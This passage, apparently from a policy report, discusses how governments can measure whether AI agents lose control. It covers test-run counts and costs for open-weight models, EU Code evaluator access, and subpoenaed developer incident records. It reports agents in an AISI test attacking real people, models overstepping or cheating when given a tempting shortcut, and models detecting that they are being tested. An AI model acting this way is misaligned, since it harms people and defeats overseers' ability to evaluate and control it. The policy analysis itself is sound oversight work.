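Most of what outsiders know about loss of control comes from other methods. Investigators read the agents' transcripts after the July breach, Anthropic replayed its own incidents with altered evidence, and OpenAI built a trap for Astra. AISI produced some of the best figures on propensity by accident, when agents in its July test attacked real people. That episode also exposed a gap in the law. Government laboratories test some of the most capable models and can lose control of an agent too, but the EU Code and SB 53 put duties on the companies that provide or develop models, and the July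 FRONTIER Act excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk.

A government can learn a good deal about the propensity of an open-weight model without the developer's help. It can download the model, give it realistic work with a tempting way to cheat, and repeat the test as often as it likes. If a model oversteps in one run out of 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. At AISI's estimate of $46 for a long run with GLM-5.2, that would cost about $1.4 million, and with DeepSeek V4-Pro only about $36,000. A national institute could afford either, though it would also need to build an environment that could contain the model when it overstepped.

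The model might detect that it was being tested, and the result would apply only to the version and set-up the institute tested. But 37 of the 40 variants listed on GLM-5.3's download page were compressed copies, so testing the original and a few popular compressions would probably cover much of what honest businesses run. AISI notes that access to weights also allows some kinds of safety research that are otherwise impossible, and one of its own teams does this research.

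A government assessing a closed model depends on what the developer will show it or what the law can make the developer show. Under the EU Code, outside evaluators get access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards and, where available, its written reasoning. Companies must also send the EU's AI Office at least five random samples from each relevant test. Five samples have only about a 5 per cent chance of including behaviour that occurs in one run out of 100, so the office should use its power to ask for more.

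Developers' records are more valuable than any test an institute could run, because they cover millions of runs in which nobody was trying to make the model misbehave. Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. If the complaint is accurate, the state's investigation found about three times as many incidents as the company had published. Auditors could examine such records without a lawsuit. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

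No comparable set of records exists for an open-weight model. The developer has the training logs (Z.ai's are probably out of reach of a Western subpoena), but the logs of everyday use belong to thousands of separate businesses. Under the EU Code, developers should tell these businesses how to report serious incidents, but the Code doesn't require the businesses to look for them. The Kill Switch Act would require only businesses that earned $500 million from the model to report.
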